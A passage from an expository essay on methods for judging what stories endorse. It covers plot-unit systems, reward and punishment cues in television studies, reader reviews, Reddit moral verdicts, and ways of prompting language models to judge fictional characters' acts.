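Early attempts to automate the second and third steps relied on *plot units*, a notation that Lehnert proposed in 1981 for summarizing stories. The notation represents a story as a sequence of *affect states* for each character. A state can be positive, negative or mental (a plan or goal). For example, a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat is in a negative state, which motivates a plan to ask an eagle to pull the bone out. The request gives both animals a mental state. If the eagle succeeds, both get a positive state, because each has done what it set out to do.

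Goyal, Riloff and Daumé (2010), in *Automatically Producing Plot Unit Representations for Narrative Text*, built the first program to produce complete plot units without human help. They called it AESOP and tested it on fables. It works in four steps:

1. It looks up words in several dictionaries to find those that suggest a positive, negative or mental state.
2. It finds the characters. The researchers chose only fables with exactly two, both named in the title, so AESOP can often match a pronoun to a character by elimination.
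3. It uses grammar to assign each state to a character. In "Mary laughed", the positive state is Mary's. If one character acts on another, the state belongs to the character acted upon, and the one who acts gets a positive state for having accomplished something.
4. It links the states. If one word gives states to both characters, AESOP connects them. It also connects each state to the same character's next state, if the notation allows it.

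The third step requires knowing which acts are good or bad for their target. "The cat ate the mouse" is good for the cat and bad for the mouse, but sentiment dictionaries treat "eat" as neutral. Goyal and colleagues therefore collected verbs from web text. They reasoned that villains mostly do things that are bad for people, and rescuers things that are good for them. They listed 40 words for evil characters, such as "monster" and "terrorist", and 40 for kind ones, such as "angel" and "rescuer", then searched for phrases like "chased by a monster".

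This worked for harmful verbs but not for beneficial ones. In samples checked by human judges, 72.5% of the villains' verbs were confirmed as harmful, but only about 39% of the kind characters' verbs were confirmed as beneficial. People largely agree that being chased, sued or orphaned is bad, but they disagree about whether being feared or envied is good. *Toward Plot Units* (Goyal, Riloff and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier version of AESOP that left out the beneficial verbs because so many were neutral. A program built this way will detect punishments more reliably than rewards.

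On 15 test fables, AESOP's F1 score for affect states was 45 out of 100, compared with 31 for a simple program that assigned every state to every character in the clause. AESOP scored 51 for mental states, 49 for negative states and 35 for positive states. In these tests, people had already worked out which character each pronoun referred to. On a slightly stricter version of the test, AESOP's score dropped from 43 to 34 when it had to resolve the pronouns itself.

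The links matter most for connecting an act to its outcome, and AESOP was much worse at them.

| Link | F1 with correct states supplied | F1 with AESOP's own states |
|---|---|---|
| One event affects both characters | 82 | 25 |
| A plan leads to success or failure | 92 | 5 |
| A state motivates a plan | 72 | 12 |

A link counts as correct only if both states it connects are correct, so errors in the states multiply. When the states are correct, connecting each one to the next works very well, probably because a fable describes the outcome of a plan almost immediately, while a novel can put 20 chapters and a dozen other plans between a plan and its outcome.

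Even a perfect version of AESOP would need changes before it could detect reward and punishment. It gives a positive state to anyone who completes an act, including John in "John killed Paul". If we counted that state as a reward, nearly every completed crime in fiction would count as rewarded. AESOP's links also always have a plan on at least one end, so they can't lead directly from a success to a later misfortune, which is the pattern of a punished crime.

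A current language model doesn't need these steps for a fable, because it can directly answer what happened to the thief and why. The test on *Moral Stories* showed that recognizing whether an outcome is good or bad is also fairly easy, but each consequence in that collection was a single sentence written to follow from a single action.

In long works, the distance between an act and its outcome is the greater difficulty. Rosenbusch's program found more acts when it was given a novel in short sections, but an act's outcome will often be in a different section. One solution is to list the acts first, then have the model search the rest of the book for the outcome of each important one and quote the passage that connects the two. A person can then check a sample of the quotations. Testing this method on stories unfamiliar to the model is safer, since its training may have included the ending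 of a well-known work like *Macbeth*.

### Clear and ambiguous cues in children's television

People have tested this signal on television more than anywhere else, mainly because they worried about what children were learning from it. A *reinforcement cue* marks an act as desirable or undesirable through a reward, a punishment or a character's role as hero or villain. *Moral clarity decreases as viewer age increases* (2022), an analysis of 30 popular American children's shows, classifies these cues as clear or ambiguous.

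| Act | Clear cue | Ambiguous cue |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | It brings a reward, or a hero does it | It brings a punishment, or a villain does it |
| Immoral | It brings a punishment, or a villain does it | It brings a reward, or a hero does it |

Shows popular with children aged 6 to 17 had more ambiguous cues than shows popular with those aged 2 to 5, and shows popular with teenagers had the most. The cues are very clear in material for young children, such as the *Goofus and Gallant* strips, so a program trained on it will learn to rely on cues that become less dependable as the audience gets older.

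The table combines two cues that can conflict: the outcome of an act and the role of the character who commits it. If a hero steals and goes to prison for it, the punishment is clear, but the hero's role makes it unclear whether the story endorses the theft. Someone studying endorsement should code the two cues separately, because the role is misleading when a hero is punished.

Whether a cue counts as "ambiguous" also depends on the coders' own morals, since they have to decide whether an act is moral before they can say whether the cue fits. Suppose a girl lies to protect a friend and everyone thanks her. Coders who regard lying as immoral will call this cue ambiguous, although the show may clearly present her lie as right. When a story rewards something that coders consider wrong, it may confuse viewers, or its moral view may just differ from the coders'.

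### How much wrongdoing goes unpunished

Television shows don't punish everything they disapprove of, so we can't treat an unpunished act as an approved one. Researchers who coded 225 episodes of 15 crime dramas, medical dramas, sitcoms and daily soaps found that most norm violations were nonviolent, and that lying, swearing and verbal attacks were the most common. Characters often broke norms for selfish reasons and received little punishment, though this varied with the type of violation. Other characters rarely forgave them, and hardly anyone reflected on what had happened.

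A study of Dutch prime-time television from spring 2012 seems to point the other way. Its coders examined 3,993 people and characters in 485 programs and recorded the consequences for 720 who had done something wrong. About 65% were punished, 27% faced no consequences, 5% had mixed results and 3% were rewarded. Roughly half of the wrongdoers were fictional, and the rest appeared in news and entertainment programs.

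The difference may partly come from what the coders counted. In the Dutch study, they counted behavior as a transgression only if it unmistakably broke a law or norm, or if another character condemned it. This rule excludes many small lies and insults that nobody in the show minds, which are the acts most likely to go unpunished, so the study's figure of two thirds is probably too high for wrongdoing in general.

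Morally mixed characters, who made up 47% of the fictional cast, escaped consequences more often than bad ones. The researchers write in their summary that bad characters always faced punishment, but their test statistics imply that about 80% did, compared with a little over 60% of mixed characters. Bad characters mostly broke the law, while mixed characters mostly broke social or professional rules, so the type of offense may explain the gap as much as the type of character does. The coders also classified characters as bad partly because others in the program condemned them, which made some link with punishment likely from the start.

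Perpetrators also escape punishment in most violent television scenes, according to *National Television Violence Study, Volume 1* (1997), which reports on the first year of the American study and covers about 2,500 hours of television. *Study Finds Violence Is Prevalent in Children's TV Shows* (Walsh, 1998) says the final report, on 2,750 shows, reached a similar conclusion. The researchers were particularly concerned about cartoons in which an attractive character commits violence that seems justified and has few consequences. *UW prof finds TV ratings don't always alert parents* (Wolff, 1998) adds that television often presented violence as an easy and effective way to solve problems.

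They were concerned that children would copy what they saw. Whether the show approves hardly matters for that purpose, but it matters a great deal for judging endorsement. Hwang's thesis helps here because it reanalyzes the study's third year and separates good perpetrators, who consider other people's needs, from bad ones, who act in their own interest.

| | Good perpetrators | Bad perpetrators |
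|---|---|---|
| Violent interactions | 4,731 | 7,200 |
| In a scene with a reward | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| In a scene with a punishment | 41.4% | 38.9% |
| Presented as justified | 64.1% | 5.2% |

The coders considered violence justified if the program portrayed it as morally correct in the circumstances, which comes close to asking whether the program endorses it. By that standard, programs endorsed very little of the bad perpetrators' violence, yet about 61% of it occurred in scenes without any punishment. At least 56% of it must therefore have been both unjustified and unpunished in the scene. Treating every unpunished act as approved would be wrong in all of these cases.

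Suppose a program used only the punishment cue to classify a perpetrator as good or bad. Before it checks the scene, the chance that he is bad is 60.3%, the share of bad perpetrators in the table. If it finds no punishment, the chance rises slightly to 61.3%, though we would expect it to fall.

This result is partly due to how the coders recorded punishment. They marked it once for each scene, and Hwang then applied that mark to every violent act in the scene. If a detective punches a kidnapper and then arrests him, the detective's punch is also counted as punished. If the coders had recorded who received each punishment and for which act, good and bad perpetrators might look quite different. A program that only searches for signs of punishment near an act will make the same mistake.

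How a study defines reward matters just as much. Hwang cites a 1987 study by Potter and Ware in which heroes on prime-time television were rewarded for 92% of their violent acts. In her own data, the figure for good perpetrators was 36%.

Motive was a much better cue than punishment. Good perpetrators acted to protect a life in 57% of cases and bad ones in 6%, so someone who uses violence to protect a life has an 86% chance of being good. Some of this difference comes from defining a good perpetrator as one who considers others. But a program could often find the motive in the text, whereas it would have to infer whether the violence was justified.

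### Why genre matters

Different genres lead us to expect different outcomes. Bilandzic, Schnell and Sukalla (2019), in *The cultivation of idealistic moral expectations*, describe the usual moral patterns of three television genres. In crime drama, a crime disturbs the social order, and the police restore it by catching the criminal. In sitcoms, likable people behave oddly or tactlessly, and the show invites viewers to accept them as they are. In medical drama, doctors go to great lengths for their patients, sometimes breaking the hospital's rules and risking their careers.

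An unpunished murderer at the end of a detective story is therefore surprising, and we should look for a reason. The victim may have deserved it, or the writer may want us to feel that justice has failed. A sitcom character who gets away with a lie needs no such explanation. As Bilandzic and colleagues note, a violation can also go unpunished at first and be punished only at the end. In a series with one long plot, a program that reads a single episode may miss the punishment.

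Films and series also differ. *Not how much, but how* (2021) analyzes 147 hours of television and examines separately whether a program presents violence as legitimate and whether the aggressor benefits from it. News programs, series and soaps were more likely to present violence as illegitimate, while films tended to present it as legitimate or leave its legitimacy unclear. In fiction other than series and soaps, violence mostly had good consequences for the aggressor. An aggressor's success is therefore weaker evidence of approval in a film than in a soap, where it is less common.

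Some invented figures show how much these differences could matter to a classifier. Assume that, before we know the outcome, a story is equally likely to approve or condemn an act, and that condemned and approved acts lead to punishment at the following rates.

| Genre | Condemned acts punished | Approved acts punished | Chance of condemnation if punished | Chance of condemnation if unpunished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
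| Detective story | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| Sitcom | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |
| Tragedy | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

For the sitcom, the last figure is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) = 42%, because 70% of condemned acts and 95% of approved ones go unpunished. Finding no punishment therefore lowers the original 50% only slightly. It lowers it much more in the detective story, where nearly every condemned act is punished. Punishment is strong evidence of condemnation in both genres but weak evidence in tragedy, where good people often suffer too.

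A classifier should therefore estimate these rates separately for each genre, using stories in which people have labeled endorsement directly. It also needs to distinguish an act that has no consequences by the end of the story from one whose consequences come after the part the classifier has read. Until it has good estimates, it should treat a lack of punishment as weak evidence of endorsement and rely more on other signals.

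### When good characters suffer

In the first scene of *King Lear*, the king asks his three daughters to say how much they love him. Two of them flatter him. The third, Cordelia, refuses to exaggerate, and he disinherits her. She is hanged in prison near the end of the play. Hardly anyone thinks the play condemns honesty, but all four steps of the method seem to show that it does, because Cordelia's refusal directly causes her disinheritance and, less directly, her death.

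In 1681, Nahum Tate rewrote *King Lear* so that Cordelia survives and marries, and his version dominated the English stage for about a century and a half. She refuses to flatter her father in both versions, and both clearly take her side, even though she dies in Shakespeare's. If a character's fate determined what a play endorses, Shakespeare's version would condemn her refusal.

The third step is mistaken. An outcome can follow an act because the act caused it or because the character deserved it, and only a deserved outcome is evidence of condemnation. To tell them apart, we can ask who imposes the penalty and whether the story supports that person. Lear disinherits Cordelia in a rage and later begs her forgiveness, and Edmund, a villain, orders her hanging. Neither penalty is evidence that the play condemns her. The scheme for children's shows treats a punished moral act as an ambiguous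 cue, but the play clearly sympathizes with Cordelia.

Lear's own suffering is harder to code. He was wrong to banish Cordelia, and he loses his power, his sanity and finally Cordelia herself because of it. This is good evidence that the play condemns what he did. But few readers think he deserved all of it, and the size of a misfortune also depends on genre, since a character in a tragedy may lose everything over an error that a sitcom would resolve in half an hour. A program therefore shouldn't use the size of a misfortune to measure how strongly a story disapproves.

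The same problem arises in cheerful stories. When a hospital in a medical drama fires a doctor for breaking a rule to save a patient, the show may still present her as a hero. Her dismissal can even strengthen the impression that she was right, because it shows what she was willing to give up.

### The lion keeps the lamb

Applied to "The Wolf and the Lion", the four steps give these results.

| Act | What follows | Code |
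|---|---|---|
| The wolf steals the lamb | The lion takes it from him | Punishment |
| The lion takes the lamb | He still has it when the fable ends | Reward |
| The wolf accuses the lion | The lion mocks him | Punishment |
| The lion jeers | Nothing | Neither |

The method works well for the wolf. He loses the lamb in much the same way that he got it, which makes the loss look deserved even though the lion does not set out to punish him. The narrator's word "stolen" supports the same conclusion. The wolf's complaint also fails, which fits the candidate moral that a wrongdoer can't complain about being wronged.

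Taken alone, the lion's reward suggests that the fable approves of robbery, but both of the morals discussed earlier treat the seizure as a wrong. The television study's definitions wouldn't resolve this, because under them the lion would be both rewarded and punished. The lamb would count as a material reward, and the wolf's "unrighteously" would count as condemnation from another character, even though the wolf is a thief himself.

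AESOP might miss the wolf's punishment. If we apply its rules by hand to the narrator's sentences, and assume that its dictionaries mark "stolen" and "seizing" as harmful, both thieves get a positive state for accomplishing something. The rules assign the harm to the lamb rather than the wolf, and the lamb doesn't count as a character because it isn't in the title.

The lion has to succeed for the plot to work, since the wolf can lose the lamb only if someone takes it. Whoever punishes a wrongdoer in a story usually wins, at least for a while, whether he is a judge or another thief. And because the fable stops at the lion's joke, we never learn whether the lion is punished later.

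## Using reader reviews and community verdicts

If a text leaves us unsure about an act, as the fable does with the lion's robbery, we can find out what its readers think. Their reactions are the most direct evidence of what a community endorses, but weaker evidence of what the author or the work endorses, because readers can misread a novel or condemn an act that it celebrates.

Reviewers also mix different kinds of statements. In a review of *Frankenstein*, "Victor was wrong to abandon the monster he created" is the reader's own judgment of an act, "Shelley wants us to blame Victor" is a claim about what the novel endorses, and "I loved it" expresses enjoyment of the book. A program that treats all three as approval or disapproval of the same thing will produce a meaningless average.

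### Turning reviews into judgments

To get from a pile of reviews to a community's judgment of an act, we need to do four things:

1. Separate the sentences that retell the plot from those that give an opinion.
2. Work out which character, and if possible which act, each opinion is about.
3. Group opinions that mean the same thing and count how many reviewers hold each.
4. Report how far the reviewers disagree as well as their average view.

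Holur, Shahsavari and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling social readers*, built a program that does much of this. They collected between 2,482 and 2,956 usable reviews from the book review website Goodreads for each of five novels: *Frankenstein*, *The Hobbit*, *Of Mice and Men*, *Animal Farm* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

The program first groups the different names for a character. It learns that "Bilbo" and "Baggins" are the same hobbit because reviewers describe both as dealing with the wizard Gandalf in similar ways. To find opinions, it looks for sentences that describe what a character is like. From "Snowball was humble and a good leader", about a pig in *Animal Farm*, it extracts "humble" and "a good leader". The language model BERT then converts each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, and another program sorts them into clusters.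 Holur and colleagues call each cluster an *impression*. These are four of the impressions of Bilbo:

| Impression | Some of the reviewers' phrases |
|---|---|
| Unimpressive | "reluctant", "not as cool", "not the type of hero" |
| Admirable | "likable", "resourceful", "such a strong character" |
| Thief | "a thief", "the burglar", "their designated burglar" |
| Respectable | "a respectable hobbit", "a sensible hobbit" |

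Bilbo joins the expedition as its burglar, so phrases such as "their designated burglar" merely describe his job. A program that counts positive and negative words would probably still treat "thief" as a criticism. It also doesn't connect reviewers' mentions of his stealing with their praise for him. We can't tell from these clusters whether anyone thinks it is all right to steal from a dragon.

Reviewers are more divided on Victor Frankenstein. Some call him "responsible" or "instinctively good", and others call him a "selfish brat" or the "real monster". Holur and colleagues measure how varied the impressions of a character are by scoring the similarity of each pair of clusters from −2 to 2 and calculating the spread of the scores. They call this spread the character's complexity.

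Complexity is a poor measure of how divided a community is. It gives a small cluster the same weight as a large one, so it doesn't show how many reviewers hold each view. It also tends to be higher for characters who get more attention. And it can't distinguish a community in which half the readers admire Victor and half despise him from one in which every reader does both. Researchers could tell these apart by recording who wrote each phrase.

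The similarity scores are also rough. The program rated "lawyer", a cluster for Atticus Finch in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, as nearly the opposite of "responsible", a cluster for Victor. Holur and colleagues suggest that the readers, BERT or both may be biased against lawyers. Five people checked the part of the program that reconstructs the order of events and found it right about 76% to 96% of the time, depending on the novel, but the impressions have no comparable score.

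A study of endorsement would need opinions about acts, which this method often misses. *Of Mice and Men* ends with George killing his friend Lennie. A reviewer who writes "George did the right thing" has judged the killing, but the sentence doesn't fit the pattern because it doesn't describe what George is like. When the program collects events, it also skips sentences containing "would", "could" or "should", because they describe things that may not have happened. This is sensible for reconstructing a plot, but a study of endorsement would need to keep sentences like "George should have let him run".

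Given a list of the novel's main acts, a current language model could read each review and mark whether the reviewer approves of each act, condemns it, is undecided or doesn't mention it. "Doesn't mention it" will be by far the most common answer. Shahsavari, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Automated Pipeline for Character and Relationship Extraction* that each reader usually mentions only some of a novel's characters and relationships. Even thousands of reviews may therefore contain few judgments of a minor act.

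### What a rating of *Lolita* can show

Star ratings can't replace readers' opinions about the acts in a story, though they are much easier to collect. In Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* (1955), for example, the narrator, Humbert Humbert, sexually abuses a young girl and defends himself in seductive prose. A reader can give the novel five stars and still consider him a monster.

Salvia (2026), in *Character Identification with a Morally Controversial Protagonist*, separates readers' identification with a character from their appreciation of the book. She collected English-language Goodreads reviews of *Lolita* and had each one marked for whether the reader identified with Humbert, which means temporarily taking on his identity and perspective, or refused to. She measured the sentiment of the reviews separately and used the star rating only as a sign of how much the reader appreciated the book.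 She could then test whether readers who identified with Humbert also rated the novel more highly.

Identification isn't approval either. A reader may be drawn into Humbert's perspective for a hundred pages and then be horrified at having gone along with him. Some invented reviews show how little the stars reveal about the judgments we want:

| Review | Stars | Reader's view of Humbert's conduct | What the reader thinks the novel endorses |
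|---|---|---|---|
| "A masterpiece. Nabokov lets a monster convict himself." | 5 | Condemns it | Condemns the abuse |
| "A doomed and beautiful love story." | 5 | Excuses it | Excuses the abuse |
| "Nabokov makes child abuse look romantic. Vile." | 1 | Condemns it | Excuses the abuse |
| "He's a monster, we get it. So slow." | 1 | Condemns it | Probably condemns the abuse |

Programs that count positive and negative words would also be unreliable on these reviews. A glowing review contains the negative words "monster" and "convict", while the only review that excuses Humbert contains "beautiful" and "love".

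Average ratings can hide strong disagreement among readers. Aarhus University's *The book only gets 3 stars, but is considered great literature* describes a study of about 9,000 American novels, just over 2,000 of which had middling ratings on Goodreads. About 30% of these counted as important or of high quality by other measures, such as being taught in schools and universities. Within that 30%, the more readers a novel had, the more they disagreed about it, which did not happen with the less important novels. *Lolita*, for example, has a middling rating that combines strong opposing reactions.

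Judgments of acts need the same care. Suppose that 100 reviewers judge George's killing of Lennie, and we score approval as 1, condemnation as −1 and indecision as 0. The average is 0 if 45 approve, 45 condemn and 10 are undecided, but it is also 0 if all 100 are undecided. Someone who saw only the average could not tell whether the reviewers were divided or undecided.

### Who writes the reviews

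Reviews are plentiful, and *The Goodreads Classics* (2021) draws on more than 120,000 of them, but the people who write them are a small and unusual group of readers. When Holur and colleagues collected their data, *The Hobbit* had more than 2.5 million ratings but only 44,831 reviews, so fewer than 2% of the people who rated it had written a review.

Holur and colleagues report that American high school teachers at one point commonly assigned Goodreads reviews as homework, and that some of these reviews were less thoughtful as a result. Shahsavari and colleagues add that earlier reviews, film adaptations and study guides such as SparkNotes may influence reviewers. If hundreds of students call Atticus Finch a man of integrity, they may all be repeating what they learned in class, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

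Other reviewers receive something in return for their reviews. In *Who decides what is read on Goodreads?*, Hu, Diesner and colleagues (2025) gathered 331,211 reviews whose writers disclosed an incentive, a count that leaves out any undisclosed incentives. A reviewer who hopes for more such offers has more reason to praise a book than to excuse its villain, so sponsorship probably distorts ratings more than judgments of characters' acts.

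Some readers are also harsher than others, whatever they read, so two novels can seem to differ in how much readers approve of their heroes only because different people reviewed them. Where the same people have reviewed both novels, it is better to compare those people's reviews.

Reviewers may also judge a book by what they know of its author. Kill Your Darlings' *How Goodreads Is Changing Book Culture* describes reactions to J.K. Rowling's 2020 novel *Troubled Blood*, which features a cross-dressing serial killer. Goodreads reviewers objected that the character was a stereotype and linked him to Rowling's views on trans women. They could object without thinking that the novel approves of murder, because their concern was the belief about a group of people that they saw in the portrayal.

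Such reviews are good evidence of what these readers think of the novel and of Rowling. They are harder to use as evidence of the novel's own values, because we can't tell how they would have understood the killer if they had known nothing about Rowling. Comparing these reviews with ones by people who don't know her opinions would help.

### A forum that votes on conduct

Some readers state their verdicts openly, so researchers don't have to extract them from reviews. On r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum, people describe a conflict they were involved in and ask whether they were to blame. Other users reply with a standard label and explain their choice. Everyone can vote replies up or down, and after 18 hours the post officially receives the label of its top comment.

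Botzer, Gu and Weninger collected about 1.26 million labeled comments on 7,500 posts for *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021). They left out the forum's fifth label, which commenters use to ask for more information.

| Label | Who is at fault | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Not the Asshole | Not the poster | 57% |
| You're the Asshole | The poster | 30% |
| No Assholes Here | Nobody | 7% |
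| Everyone Sucks Here | Everyone involved | 6% |

Commenters judge the story as told, and on this forum the person telling it wants to come out well. Suppose the wolf from the fable posted his story. If he admitted stealing the lamb before the lion took it, commenters might well answer "Everyone Sucks Here", which fits the candidate morals that treat both animals as wrongdoers. If he mentioned only the lion's robbery, they would probably side with him.

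Researchers usually simplify the labels. Botzer and colleagues, for example, count "Everyone Sucks Here" as a judgment against the poster, so their data would show that the commenters blamed the wolf but not that they also blamed the lion. Anyone studying endorsement should keep the original labels.

The forum's stories also differ from fiction, which limits what we can learn from them. The poster is at once the real author, the narrator and a character, and the events are supposed to have happened. A verdict therefore shows what the community thinks of someone's conduct, but not how readers would work out the values of a novel. Verdicts are still useful for studying narrators. When a poster defends what he did and the forum finds him at fault, the verdict records that readers disapprove of an act the narrator approves of.

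Botzer and colleagues used the labeled comments to train a version of BERT to recognize whether a comment blames the poster. It was 89% accurate, compared with 64% for always answering that the comment does not. Such a program could in principle extract verdicts from comments on other stories, but it would need further training to work on book reviews. One of the words most typical of blaming comments was "you", because commenters on the forum address the poster directly, while people reviewing *Frankenstein* don't address Victor.

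### The poster as narrator and as character

A poster can influence the verdict by what he reports doing and by how he tells it. Giorgi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these two influences in *Author as Character and Narrator*. They analyzed 38,060 long posts, of which 76.5% had the verdict "Not the Asshole" and the rest "You're the Asshole".

To study the poster as a character, they looked at sentences in which the poster is the subject or object. They used dictionaries of verbs, similar to connotation frames, to measure how much power the poster has over others and how much control over their own actions. They also tracked how positive these sentences are from the beginning of the story to the end. To study the poster as a narrator, they measured the style of the whole post, including its pronouns, emotional words and concrete words.

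| | More typical of posters found at fault | More typical of posters not found at fault |
|---|---|---|
| As a character | More positive sentences about the poster | More power and more control |
| As a narrator | "We"; words such as "think", "feel" and "if" | "I"; concrete words; mentions of family and home |

People who behaved badly tended to describe things happening to them, though we might expect them to describe themselves as pushing others around. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that these people are presenting themselves as victims, and that vague, opinionated narration may put readers off or make a post seem less truthful.

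All these differences are small. Giorgi and colleagues report them as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. The largest value for any single word was 0.27, for "my", which was more common in posts whose writers the forum did not blame. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random post by someone the forum did not blame would use "my" more than a random post by someone it did blame only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

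The word most typical of posters found at fault was "edit", which people write when they add to a post. Giorgi and colleagues note that Reddit users often do this to defend themselves after others have criticized them. The word is then a result of the verdict rather than a reason for it. A program trained to predict verdicts could learn to rely on the word, and would then do worse on posts that nobody had answered yet.

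The other differences don't show that style changes verdicts either. People who write about romantic relationships may use "we" and "feel" more than people who write about a dispute with their parents, and the two kinds of conflict may lead to different verdicts however well someone tells the story. To test the effect of narration, researchers would have to tell the same events in different ways and ask people to judge each version. Giorgi and colleagues propose something similar, changing the verbs to shift power from one character to another.

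### Close verdicts and the people behind them

The official label also doesn't show how divided the commenters were. A post can get the same label whether 95% or 52% of them side with the poster. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) therefore measure a post's controversy as the share of commenters on the losing side, which is 5% in the first case and 48% in the second.

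Botzer and colleagues count comments instead of votes because votes tend to concentrate on the majority or official verdict. They also warn that early activity can affect the outcome of voting. If the first good comment defends the poster, later users may see it first and vote for it, which can turn a slight early lead into a large one.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether knowing what others think changes people's judgments. They chose 135 posts with a total of 54,827 verdicts and recruited 2,159 adults, each of whom read two of them. The participants gave a verdict and said how confident they were. Some then saw how the forum's verdicts had split, but none of the arguments, while a control group chose topics for the post. Everyone then judged the same post again.

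Participants who saw the split changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of judgments, compared with 5.3% in the control group. The effect was strongest for people who learned that they were in the minority, who did so in 27.3% of judgments, compared with 7.9% for those in the majority.

Commenters on the forum can read earlier verdicts, and the arguments for them, before writing their own, so a verdict from 400 commenters probably does not represent 400 independent judgments. Researchers who want to know what a community thinks could ask some of its members to judge the posts without seeing any replies.

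A language model rated how certain each commenter sounded. When the minority was smaller than about 30% of commenters, the majority usually sounded more certain. When the split was closer, either side could. A narrow, hesitant majority facing a confident minority is weak evidence of approval, so it helps to record certainty along with the split. We can't use these posts to estimate how common close verdicts are on the forum, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose mostly divisive ones.

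The verdict can also depend on who comments. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, analyzed 126,716 comments by people who had revealed their age and gender in their own posts. Commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender, after accounting for differences between individual posts and commenters. This effect rose to 5.4 points when commenters shared the poster's gender but not the gender of the other person in the conflict. Commenters were also slightly more lenient toward people close to their own age.

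Women wrote 81% of these comments, so women who post get a much larger share of their replies from their own gender (about 82%) than men do (about 20%). Multiplying that difference of 62 percentage points by 3.18% gives women an advantage of about 2 percentage points, which could change the result of a nearly even vote but hardly any other.

Giorgi and colleagues and Botzer and colleagues both report that men receive more unfavorable verdicts. This alone doesn't prove that commenters are biased, because men and women may post about different kinds of conflict. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) examined whether a protagonist's declared gender affects the verdict and found no bias. This is compatible with the small effect that Hou and colleagues found, since commenters can favor their own gender without the forum as a whole treating men and women very differently.

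### Predicting how a community would react

Most stories have neither reviews nor votes. Mire and colleagues developed Social Story Frames to predict how members of an online community would react to a story posted there. Social Story Frames covers ten kinds of response.

| What the response is about | Kinds of response |
|---|---|
| The person telling the story | The overall goal of the post; the reason for including the story; the emotion behind telling it |
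| The events | Why something happened; what may happen next |
| Values | Judgments of the characters; the moral; agreement or disagreement with the view expressed |
| The reader's feelings | Feelings about the events; feelings about how the author tells the story |

The researchers gave GPT-4o a story, a summary of the conversation around it and a description of the community's purpose and rules, and had it write likely reactions of each kind. They then trained a smaller model to imitate GPT-4o and another model to sort the reactions into categories, and applied both to 6,140 stories from Reddit. The most common reason for telling a story, at 40%, was to justify or challenge a belief.

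The second model was almost perfect at recognizing whether a reaction judged a character favorably and whether it agreed with the author. It is less clear how well the reactions themselves were predicted, because the high plausibility ratings described earlier could include reactions that raters found plausible but not likely. Raters may have considered as few as 78% of the reactions at least somewhat likely.

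More importantly, opposite reactions can both be plausible. If a man posts that he skipped his brother's wedding to go fishing, the raters might accept both "Readers will find him selfish" and "Readers will admire his independence." Because the raters were outsiders, they may not know which reaction is more common on a fishing forum.

Mire and colleagues expect their method to work less well in polarized communities, where there may be no typical reaction to predict. Their results suggest reactions vary especially widely in forums about politics and world news. The predicted reactions may also be too favorable overall, because the researchers removed toxic posts, which would have provoked more criticism. Before using such predictions as evidence of a community's values, researchers should ask some of its members about a sample of the same stories, including a few that divided the community.

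## Asking a language model to judge characters, and the errors that remain

The simplest way to find out what a story endorses is to give the whole text to a language model and ask. We don't need a dictionary of verbs, a record of who gets punished or thousands of reviews. But a wrong answer is usually worded as confidently as a right one, so we have to ask precisely and know which errors to look for.

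### Whose verdict to ask for

Like a human annotator, a model that is asked "Who acted wrongly in this story?" could give its own verdict, the story's or most readers'. These can differ. Taking a stolen lamb for yourself may be wrong even if "The Wolf and the Lion" leaves the question open and most readers enjoy seeing the thief robbed. It is safer to use a separate prompt for each:

| Whose verdict | Prompt to add after the story |
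|---|---|
| The model's | "In your own view, was it wrong for the lion to take the lamb from the wolf? Answer 'wrong', 'not wrong' or 'unsure'." |
| The work's | "Does this story as a whole approve of the lion taking the lamb from the wolf, condemn it or leave the matter open? Don't give your own opinion or assume that any character speaks for the story. Quote the passages that support your answer." |
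| Readers' | "Imagine that 100 adults in the United States read this story. How many would say the lion was wrong to take the lamb from the wolf, how many would say he wasn't, and how many would be undecided?" |

A model's own judgments of characters are useful for checking its answers about what stories endorse, though they aren't evidence of endorsement. If the two always match, the model may be giving its own judgment both times.

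Each prompt names one character and one act. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) takes the same precaution in its instructions for identifying an AI assistant's verdict when people ask whether they are in the wrong. The verdict has to concern the act in question and the person who asked, even if a rewritten version calls that person "Person A". If someone asks whether it would be wrong to cancel a trip, a reply that they weren't wrong to feel disappointed doesn't say whether cancelling would be wrong.

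We also need to ask the model about endorsement separately. The guidelines in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) separate sensitive language, the author's endorsement of harm and practical instructions for causing it. "The report describes a violent incident" mentions violence without endorsing it, while "I want to hurt him" expresses a harmful intention but gives no method. If we asked only whether a chapter was harmful, we wouldn't know which of the three the model had judged.

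Even with a precise question, models have trouble telling whether a text contains a verdict. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a human's readings of the verdicts in a set of difficult answers with those of two models, Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT. The human and Opus agreed on 88% of 116 answers. In the 91 cases where both found a verdict, they always agreed on its direction, so all their disagreements were about whether there was one. The human and GPT agreed less often, on 78% of 120 answers, but disagreed about the direction only once. This weakness matters a lot for judging what a story endorses, because stories often leave an act unjudged.

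### Choosing the moral of a fable

The MORABLES test asks what a story teaches, which is a version of the question about the work. Marcuzzo and colleagues gave models each of their 709 fables with five possible morals. The right answer was usually the moral published with the fable. They built the four wrong ones as follows:

1. They took the moral of another fable with similar characters.
2. They took the moral of yet another fable and inserted adjectives that describe the characters in this one.
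3. They had GPT-4o write a moral from a list of the characters' traits, without seeing the story.
4. They had GPT-4o write a moral from the first 10% of the story's sentences. The fables average fewer than six sentences, so this is usually just the opening.

One wrong option for "The Wolf and the Lion" is that people who act at the wrong moment may be "jeeringly ridiculed by the innocent". This is evidently another fable's moral with "jeeringly" and "innocent" added. A model that only matches words to the story could choose it.

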